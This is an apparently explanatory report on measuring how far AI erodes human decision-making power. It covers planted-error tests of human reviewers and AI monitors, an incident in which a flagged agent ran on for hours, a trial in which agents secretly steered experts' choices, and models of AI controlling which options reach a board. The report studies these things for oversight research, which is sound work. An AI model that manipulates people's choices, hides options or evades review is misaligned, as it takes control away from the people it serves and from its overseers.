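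Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation, and this was true of all three forms. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. High ratings are therefore a poor warning sign, because people can't object to a distortion they haven't noticed. Users' preference for these conversations also creates a commercial problem, because AI companies train their models on people's preferences. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

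Anthropic could repeat the main study every December. A new rating model could distort comparisons between years, as with Anthropic's indexes, and the retention limits would make it hard to rescore old conversations outside the feedback data with that model. Other AI companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots, because Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales.

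### Planting errors to test reviewers

Approval rates and counts of interruptions don't show how carefully anyone checked the work. Neither does Anthropic's estimate that 73% of agents' tool calls involved a human in some way. Planting errors is a more direct way to test how carefully people check, because the tester knows which proposals they should reject.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) recommends such tests for companies that use AI agents to develop new models. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, in its agents' ordinary work, then count how many got past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals for decisions that it reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run, and count how many the responsible staff overrode.

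Suppose a company plants 200 flaws among 10,000 code changes, and reviewers catch 120 of them. Their detection rate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points for sampling error. The planted flaws also help to estimate how many real ones the reviewers missed. If they found 90 real flaws at the same detection rate, the changes contained about

90 / 0.60 = 150

real flaws, of which 60 went through. The company would also need to record how often reviewers rejected sound work, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw.

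The estimate of 60 missed flaws is valid only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows that AI systems miss some types of error more than others. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He tested no human reviewers, but if AI monitors in companies also miss omissions, people would need to catch them. A test that planted only faulty lines of code would not show whether people could.

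US regulators already require tests of this kind in other fields. Airport screeners are shown X-ray scans with fake weapons, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know, alongside samples from real patients. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They quote Anthropic saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo carries out such tests, so it has an interest in more companies adopting them.

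Reviewers who suspect a planted-error test are likely to look harder, which would make the detection rate too high. A reviewer who spots a flaw may also be unable to stop the change. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise or authority to change anything. The test should therefore record whether the reviewer managed to stop the change, and how long it took. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

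Chan and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs fewer resources, a review of past defects. It would also record how much AI had helped with each check and how long each defect went unnoticed. The review requires no deception, but it misses defects that are never found.

Companies could run planted-error tests every year, but an outside examiner should choose the errors and count the results, because a company could raise its score by planting obvious ones. The examiner could keep some of the errors secret and unchanged so that results are comparable from year to year, and replace the rest as agents start to make different mistakes.

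### Experiments on over-reliance

Experiments with volunteers suggest that AI advice can weaken people's judgement even when they are free to ignore it. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer questions or say they did not know. With access to AI advice, they almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more incorrect answers and were more confident in them. Rewarding accuracy reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Participants then asked for advice less often, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and answered more accurately.

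Reviewers in organisations often refer a case to someone more senior because they admit they do not know the answer. If AI advice removes their doubt, they will refer fewer cases, and the records will show a smooth process with few disputes. The effect of the reward suggests that holding reviewers responsible for their mistakes would help but not solve the problem.

Professionals may also be susceptible to AI influence. Pistillo and colleagues report that in a trial Anthropic ran on experts' research decisions, 86% of participants' choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues don't give the rate at which people would have chosen that option anyway, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If each decision had two equally attractive options, people would have picked the favoured one half the time without any influence, so the agent changed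 about 36 choices in 100. If most people already preferred the favoured options, the agent changed far fewer.

Neither result shows how often people defer to AI in their ordinary jobs, where they know the subject and see the consequences. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight research is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A university could still repeat the same experiment every year with new participants, but it would need to write the AI's advice in advance, with a fixed share of wrong answers. Otherwise, a fall in over-reliance could just mean that the chatbot had improved.

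### Whether skills survive the use of AI

People can take a decision back from AI only if someone still knows how to make it, and no one at the invented food wholesaler still did. Skill also matters while the system is running, because someone who can no longer do the work would struggle to notice when the AI does it badly.

Direct evidence of such a loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published data from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it for some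 other patients.

The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier in ways the data did not capture, or detection may vary with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasted.

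A Norwegian trial lasted longer and included a period after the doctors had stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

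| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, so Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill. They suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

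The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the less experienced group, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven doctors in this group performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

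The Polish study is relevant to a hospital whose AI system fails for a day, and the Norwegian one to a hospital that stops using AI permanently. In both studies, the doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove. Skills would probably fade faster if AI did the whole examination and doctors stopped practising. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it can't show what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the first day. These people matter most in the long run, because they will replace the doctors who learned without AI.

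People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigators who can no longer steer by the stars but have satellite positioning. The loss matters if people need the skill to recognise a bad decision or to take over from the AI, and no other system can do the job.

Medical registries could repeat this research every year. Norway's national register of colonoscopies, Gastronet, already supplied the data for the trial. If hospitals performed a random selection of examinations without AI each year, the register could track how well doctors manage alone. By a standard calculation, a four-in-five chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% would require about 1,400 such examinations a year. Random selection matters because doctors who chose when to do without AI would probably choose the easy cases. This would be harder in accounting or law, where no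 register records how often a professional gets the answer right.

### The US government's list of AI uses

The United States has required federal agencies to list their uses of AI since an executive order in 2020, as Brookings notes, and Congress later put the requirement into law. Each "use case" is one application of AI for one purpose. In the latest edition, 56 agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the total at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while their generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282.

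Much of this growth may come from better reporting. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes the 2024 edition as a significant expansion of earlier ones, which suggests that its counts are not directly comparable with theirs. In the 2025 edition, NASA reported 425 uses, up from about 18. That rise accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the total probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's contribution.

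The list also includes planned uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half. But the total leaves out some of the most widespread AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, exempts the Department of Defense and lets agencies consolidate common commercial products instead of reporting them one by one. If an agency replaced ten small systems with one commercial assistant for all its staff, its count could fall while its use of AI grew.

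Above all, the total number of AI uses doesn't distinguish an AI that advises from one that decides. A chatbot that summarises reports for a dozen analysts and a system that screens a million benefit claims each count as one use. Agencies have to mark "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum standards for managing risk, but FedScoop found that agencies vary widely in how they disclose these uses. The label is also based on what is at stake, so it doesn't show whether an official makes the final decision.

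The inventory is the easiest of these sources to continue because the law requires it every year. The budget office could make it much more informative by adding three questions about each high-impact use: how many cases the system handled that year, how many of its results a person approved before they took effect, and how often that person changed the result. Planting errors would help interpret how often people make changes. The office would also need to keep the definitions the same for several years.

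### Workers managed by software

Surveys of workers reach the people affected by delegated decisions, rather than those who delegate them. A warehouse worker may never open a chatbot but still have a program set every shift. *A new world of work* reports a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions. In that survey, 17% of workers said that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent, 16% said that one allocated their tasks, and 10% said that one determined when they had to work.

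The last of these questions comes closest to measuring a delegated decision. Workers may say that a program allocates their tasks when it only suggests a list that a supervisor edits, and they would not necessarily know this. Monitoring delegates no decision unless a person or another program acts on the results. The questions also cover software in general, so a simple rota program that follows a manager's rules counts the same as an AI model that makes its own predictions.

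The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a larger survey, AIM-WORK, in 2024 and 2025. It covered 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states, according to *The Algorithmic Workplace*, an article by the researchers in Social Europe. The researchers distinguish digital monitoring, which means collecting data about workers and their work through digital devices, from algorithmic management, in which software helps to direct the work. The JRC found that monitoring was common, especially of working hours, and that algorithmic management was less common. A third of workers used AI for their jobs.

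This evidence does not yet show a trend. JRC's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that an earlier JRC survey found between 10% and 20% of workers were subject to such practices, but that survey covered only Germany and Spain. Eurofound repeats its survey only every few years. Eurostat could produce yearly figures by adding Eurofound's three questions to the labour force survey it already coordinates across the EU. It could also ask workers whether anyone at their workplace could change the program's decision if they objected, and whether anyone had done so in the past year.

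## Proposed measures of who holds decision-making power

Hospital registers and worker surveys cover one profession or one kind of decision at a time. Several researchers have proposed measures of decision-making power across a whole economy or state. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing them, list indicators for the economy, culture and politics. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a mathematical model of who can settle a decision, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have designed an index of power. Most of these measures have no data yet, so the best test for now is to work out what each would record in simple cases.

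### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

The table lists the main indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, with the data each would need. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, is meant to gather such figures in one place.

| Indicator | Data that exist | What someone would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of gross domestic product (GDP) | National accounts going back decades | Evidence on what caused each change |
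| AI's share of GDP | AI companies' revenue, often unaudited | Payments for AI in each industry, and the value of the work it does |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | No economy-wide figures | Who proposed, changed and approved each decision on a fixed list, at a fixed panel of companies |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payment records, mostly without a sign of who decided | A marker on every payment that an agent starts, with its spending limit |
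| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Company accounts and share prices | A stable way to classify industries |
| Widely consumed content made by AI | Estimates of AI's share of some kinds of text | The origin of popular works, weighted by audience time |
| Relationships between people and AI | Occasional surveys and chatbot records | A regular survey of how much people confide in AI |
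| Complexity of legislation | The text of the laws | Tests of whether readers understand them |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Lists of government AI uses, with defence often left out | The number of cases AI handles and how often officials change the result |
| Whether voting still changes outcomes | Election results, opinion polls and records of new laws | An agreed method of linking them |

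### AI's share of GDP and labour's share

National accounts divide the income from production mainly between workers and the owners of capital. AI receives no wages and owns no shares, so the accounts include its contribution in companies' profits and purchases without identifying it. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to show that contribution separately from labour and capital, but statisticians would first have to decide what to count as part of it.

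Suppose a law firm with $10 million in annual revenue replaces staff who cost $2 million a year with a $200,000 AI subscription. AI's share of revenue is 2% if measured by what the firm pays for AI, and 20% if measured by what the same work would have cost with people. Payments are easier to record, but they shrink whenever AI gets cheaper.

Labour's share at this firm falls from 60% to 40%, leaving aside wages at the AI company. Suppose rival firms then buy the same software, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving of $1.8 million on to its clients. Revenue drops to $8.2 million and wages stay at $4 million, so labour's share recovers to 49% even though AI does as much of the work as before.

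Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In a hypothetical country, the oil industry produces 10 of every 100 units of output and pays 2 in wages, while other industries produce 90 and pay 58, so labour's share is 60%. If the oil price doubles and wages stay at 60, output is worth 110 and labour's share drops to about 55%, although nobody's job has changed. The share can also fall when a company gains market power and raises prices without raising pay, when unions weaken, when imports replace labour-intensive products, or when older kinds of machinery replace workers. Some changes in the share come from accounting, because small business owners can often choose whether to take their earnings as salary or profit, and statisticians have to guess how to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital.

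Kulveit and colleagues treat the US labor share as stable over the long run, but it has been less steady over shorter periods. Workers' share of US business output fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before generative AI, and economists still disagree about the causes. A fall of similar size in the late 2020s would therefore be poor evidence of AI's effect unless it was concentrated in the industries and firms that had handed the most work to AI.

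A steady labour share of income also does not show that people are still in charge. All of a delivery courier's pay counts as labour income, even if a program chooses every address, route and shift.

Household spending has a similar weakness. If AI took most paid work and the government taxed the profits to pay everyone an income, consumer spending could stay near its present share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Such a shift would show up in the share of government revenue that comes from wage taxes, which can be calculated from figures finance ministries already publish.

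### Company decisions and AI spending

"Major corporate decisions made primarily by AI" comes much closer to measuring who decides, but "major" and "primarily" both need definitions. For example, an airline that lets software set a million fares a day may give up more control than one that asks a chatbot which rival to buy. A statistical office could choose a list of decisions in advance, such as closing a site, changing the main product's price by more than 10% or dismissing a tenth of the staff, and ask the same large companies about them every year. It would also need to find out whether anyone considered an alternative to the AI's proposal, since a signature doesn't show that.

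Data on unsupervised AI spending would be easier to collect because every purchase leaves a record. But existing records don't measure this spending. The Ramp index, for example, counts businesses that buy AI, not purchases that AI makes. Banks and card companies would have to mark payments that an AI agent started and record whether a person had approved each payment or only a monthly budget.

The series would also start well above zero, because programs already trade shares and buy advertising space without anyone approving each deal. A trading program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares a hundred times a day makes $100 million of purchases, though it never has more than $1 million at stake. Adding these purchases to agents' orders for office chairs would produce a total that mostly reflected share trading. Separate totals for trading, inventory orders and household shopping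 would be more useful.

### Content and legislation

Existing estimates of AI-written text measure what people produce, while Kulveit and colleagues ask what people widely consume. The two can differ greatly. If AI made 40% of the new songs on a music service but attracted 1% of the listening time, either figure could be reported as AI's share of music. Streaming services hold the listening records, but they would need reliable information about how each song was made to measure AI's share of listening.

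Even the consumption figure would leave out AI's role in choosing what people see. A film that people wrote, acted in and edited counts as human-made even if a recommendation system picked it for every viewer. People can also produce a lot of work and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal within modern states even though many of their artists now use modern tools to create more elaborate work and share it more widely.

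Complexity of legislation is the easiest indicator to calculate, because anyone can count the words, long sentences and cross-references in a country's laws, including for years before AI existed. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as a proxy for whether people can understand the law, but it is a weak one. Tax codes became very long without AI, and a law can score as simple while leaving the whole decision to a machine, as in "Benefits shall equal the amount that the department's model calculates". A better measure would be how well a sample of lawyers and other citizens, tested each year, can apply new laws to invented cases without AI.

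The effectiveness of elections is even harder to measure. Researchers can compare what voters said they wanted with what governments later did, but a close match would not prove that voters had influence if AI-made media had shaped their opinions.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from the group that makes a decision and uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a common choice. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

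The model has three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a decision;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- their composition, or how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could reduce human control. People may lose their places in the decision-making process (human disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain places in it (AI enfranchisement), or AI may determine which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). In their model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

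A company board with five members that decides by majority shows how the metrics work. Any three members can pass a motion, and there are

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

ways to choose three members from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. Groups of four or five are also decisive, but they contain members they could do without. The next table shows what happens as AI systems replace people on the board.

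| AI members | Coalitions of three people | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When two of the five members are AIs, the three people can still pass a motion alone, and no motion can pass without at least one of them. When three are AIs, the two people can no longer pass a motion alone, but the AIs can. Control has shifted to the AIs, yet the average number of people in a minimal coalition (one with just enough votes to pass a motion) falls only from 1.8 to 1.2, the same drop as for every other replacement of a person by an AI. Anyone tracking composition should report whether all-human and all-AI coalitions can pass a motion, because the average does not show when control shifts.

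The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same in every row, so only their composition reflects AI enfranchisement here. Size changes with disenfranchisement. If two of five human directors left and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could pass a motion. The minimal size would then fall from three to two, while the composition would stay entirely human.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum requirements for human presence in important decisions. The effect of such a rule would depend on its wording. If a board of three people and two AI members needed four votes to pass a decision, the two AI members could together block anything the people wanted. This board would satisfy a rule that every decision have some human support, but not a rule that the people be able to pass decisions without AI votes.

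### Where the coalition count can mislead

The formal condition for the end state does not distinguish between people and AI systems, so it needs to be read together with composition. A board controlled by one human founder meets the condition without any AI, because the founder is its only minimal coalition. A board of five AI systems that vote by majority does not meet it, because it has ten minimal coalitions, even though people make none of the decisions.

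Counting members also assumes that they decide independently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few AI models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Suppose the board's two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, which happens one time in eight, so it wins 87.5% of votes. Each person is on the winning side 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for every member if all five were independent. If three AI members voted alike, they would win every vote. The board would then have reached the end state in practice, even though counting members would still give ten minimal coalitions.

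A decision-making body may have no AI members on paper. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons. A director who always votes as her chatbot advises would still count as human, so the composition metric would not capture the change unless someone tested how she reached her decisions. Many economic decisions also have no fixed list of members to count. A market price results from thousands of separate choices, and an analyst would have to decide whose agreement "settles" it.

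In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the end state. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. The coalition count measures none of these. If an AI system had sole control of a company's purchasing, the count would be the same whether the owners could replace it tomorrow or only after ten years. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend separately assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making.

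### An AI that chooses the options

Now suppose that all five directors are human, but an AI system prepares the choices. The company needs a site for a warehouse. The AI examines ten sites and shows the board three. All five directors would have preferred a fourth site, but they never hear of it and choose one of the three by majority vote.

If an analyst counts only voters, none of the metrics changes. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three humans. But the directors could not have secured their favourite site even by voting unanimously. If the analyst instead asks who can secure any of the original ten sites, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but each consists of the AI and three directors. Coalition size rises from three to four, and composition changes from all human to three humans and an AI. The metrics reflect agenda control only if the analyst knows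 that the other seven sites existed and counts the AI as a participant. Boudreaux says this form of control would be practically invisible to the people deciding.

An AI could even steer the board without hiding anything. Suppose the directors rank three sites as follows.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

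A majority of the directors prefers site A to site B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the board votes on two sites and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order determines the result. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Whoever knows the directors' preferences and sets the order can therefore obtain any of the three, assuming that the directors vote honestly in each round. An analyst who looked only at votes and coalitions would conclude that the human board had decided freely.

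A company could test for this by occasionally restoring a randomly chosen option that the AI had dropped, without telling the board which one it was. If the directors picked the restored option in 15 of 50 decisions, the AI had been removing options that they wanted. A low figure would be more reassuring, though the AI could still influence the board through how it describes the options. The company could draw lots for the voting order.

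RAND also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. These measures would be easier to collect across many organisations. The scope of an AI's authority seems the most useful of them for measuring agenda control, provided the record includes preparing options as well as choosing between them. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess what each new model might do to human decision-making.

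### Telling empowering use from disempowering use

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish AI use that gives people more power from use that takes it away. AI adoption can rise in either case. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers have not necessarily lost anything important, and many people would be pleased that it does so much valuable work.

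This objection is strong against most of the figures that companies and statistical offices publish. Boudreaux reports that AI has increased his agency by letting him build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. A tally of delegated tasks would count those simulations the same way as a decision he had stopped making. The post suggests adding interviews with people who use AI in a particular field, and it offers several more specific remedies.

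Researchers who study AI agents have defined a formal measure of power, called POWER, which roughly averages how well an agent could do from its present position across a wide range of possible goals. An agent with more power can achieve more kinds of things. However, the calculation assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, even if it doesn't know how. In one post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining its eight buttons, each of which has a different result. A person who knew the buttons could always get the result they wanted, while one who didn't would get it one time in eight. POWER would be the same for both. The calculation also requires a list of every state and action, which researchers can produce for a small computer game but nobody could produce for a government ministry.

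The post next suggests measuring how well people can predict what a system will do. It compares an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. A researcher could ask users to describe the output they expect, then have judges compare it with what the AI produces. But predicting an outcome is different from controlling it. A prisoner can predict tomorrow's timetable perfectly without being able to change it, and people hire experts because they can't predict the answers themselves. One reader replied that a piano empowers a composer more than a programming language that can produce any sound, because the piano's design suits a human player. A prediction test might detect part of this advantage, but not how much the player can achieve with the instrument.

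Researchers can also survey people about whether they feel disempowered. Surveys are inexpensive, can be repeated every year, and reflect people's own views of what matters to them. But people may not notice a loss of power, just as the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs did not seem to notice the problem. Another reader asks whether the characters in *The Matrix*, who believe they are living ordinary lives in the 1990s, are empowered. They would presumably answer a survey much as anyone else would.

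The post's last remedy is to plant errors to check whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions, as Pistillo and colleagues also recommend. A third reader objects that such tests mostly cover failures that are expected and easy to set up. They can miss institutional reasons for inaction, such as a manager's fear of legal liability if he responds to a problem he has recognised. The test also applies only where somebody still reviews the AI's decisions.

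### When helpful use still creates dependence

Even if every use of AI helps the person who chose it, the combined effect may be harmful. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good decisions require both a community's shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. When people learn for themselves, they also add to the shared knowledge. AI agents that give good advice reduce the incentive to learn, so the shared knowledge shrinks.

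In a hypothetical company of 100 engineers, each spends eight hours a month working out how to fix a new fault and posts the solution, which saves each of the other 99 five minutes. An AI agent would cut the eight hours to one, but the engineer would learn nothing worth posting. Each engineer gains seven hours by using the agent, so they all use it. Each then loses the 8.25 hours that the other 99 posts would have saved, and ends up 1.25 hours a month worse off. Yet in a survey, every engineer could truthfully report using AI voluntarily and saving time on the task.

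The Stone Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology issued the working paper. According to the center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit in the model, while very accurate agents do more harm than good. The model can also have a tipping point, because a community must keep working to maintain its general knowledge. These results are theoretical, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. They also depend on people remaining the source of shared knowledge. In the invented company, an agent that posted its own solutions would remove the loss.

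Kulveit and colleagues describe a related risk that begins before AI does any of the work. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it, and students have less reason to learn it. This effect would not appear in adoption figures at that stage, but it might appear in the number of trainees.

Dependence alone is not a loss of influence. City residents depend completely on farmers, but they can buy from many of them and vote on farm policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that dependence or temporary delegation is not enough to count as a permanent loss of human agency. Its definition is based on whether people can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. The engineers' dependence would therefore matter more if they had only one agent to choose from and no one left who could check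 its repairs. A measure that ignored dependence until someone complained would miss this, while one that counted all dependence as disempowerment would include most of modern life.

### An index of power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose to follow the balance of power among four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They define power as a relationship in which one party's wishes change what another does. For each pair of groups, the index would describe six aspects:

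- bases, the resources one group has, such as a technology company's data and money;
- means, how it uses them, such as by funding university research;
- scope, the behaviour it can affect, such as which topics the university studies;
- degree, how much it changes the probability of that behaviour;
- the cost to the group that exerts the influence;
- the cost to the other group of complying.

Each of the four groups can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships, so the index would need at least 72 entries. The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts from all four groups choose the indicators using the Delphi method, which consists of repeated rounds of anonymous surveys with feedback. Anonymity should make it harder for academics or employees of large technology companies to dominate the discussion.

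The index would measure power among groups of people, not between people and AI. If a technology company's managers gradually let AI make all their decisions, the index could show the technology sector gaining power over governments even though the people in that sector were losing control. Adding AI systems as a fifth group would bring the total to 120 entries and would also require changing Kim and colleagues' definition of power, which refers to the wishes of human actors. They note that critics of this tradition have identified another form of power, the ability to keep issues from being discussed, and that the framework could expand to include it. This form of power resembles RAND's agenda control.

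Kim and colleagues call a single number for a group's total power "futile", because a company may have great power over universities and little over a government. They still see value in summary indices that the public can understand, and they cite the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. It sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Adding the squares makes sense because all the shares are of the same market. A regulator could use the same formula to see whether a country's automated loan decisions depended on a few AI models.

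Indicators of human influence have no common unit, so someone has to choose how to weight them. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more human influence.

| Component | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Major company decisions made by people | 80 | 90 |
| Popular content made by people | 60 | 80 |
| Ability to take decisions back from AI | 70 | 40 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 70 | 70 |
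| **Index with half the weight on content** | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| **Index with half the weight on taking decisions back** | 70 | 62.5 |

The same data can show no change, an improvement or a decline, depending on how the scores are combined. With equal weights, a gain in human-made films and songs helps offset a large fall in the ability to recover control, even though more songs would not help a company whose purchasing system had failed. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root gives low scores more influence, but lowers the index only from 69.5 to 66.0. A series break in one component would also carry over into the total, where it would be harder to spot.

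A single number can also merge different kinds of loss. *human empowerment in an ai society*, another forum post, uses "disempowerment" for individuals losing agency, some people imposing their will on others, humanity losing the ability to steer its future, and culture drifting away from its human origins. A dictator who used AI to rule a country would cause the first two but leave a human in control. An average of all four losses would not help a government choose between a law to break up the dictator's power and a law to limit AI's role.

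*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also puts human agency on one scale, from 0 to 1, but it separates present influence from the estimated probability of losing influence permanently. A country that handed its electricity grid to AI for a month after an earthquake might have little influence over the grid that month and almost certainly recover it. In another country, engineers might still approve every change to the grid while the last people able to run it by hand retired. This second country would score higher on present influence but could face the greater risk of permanent loss.
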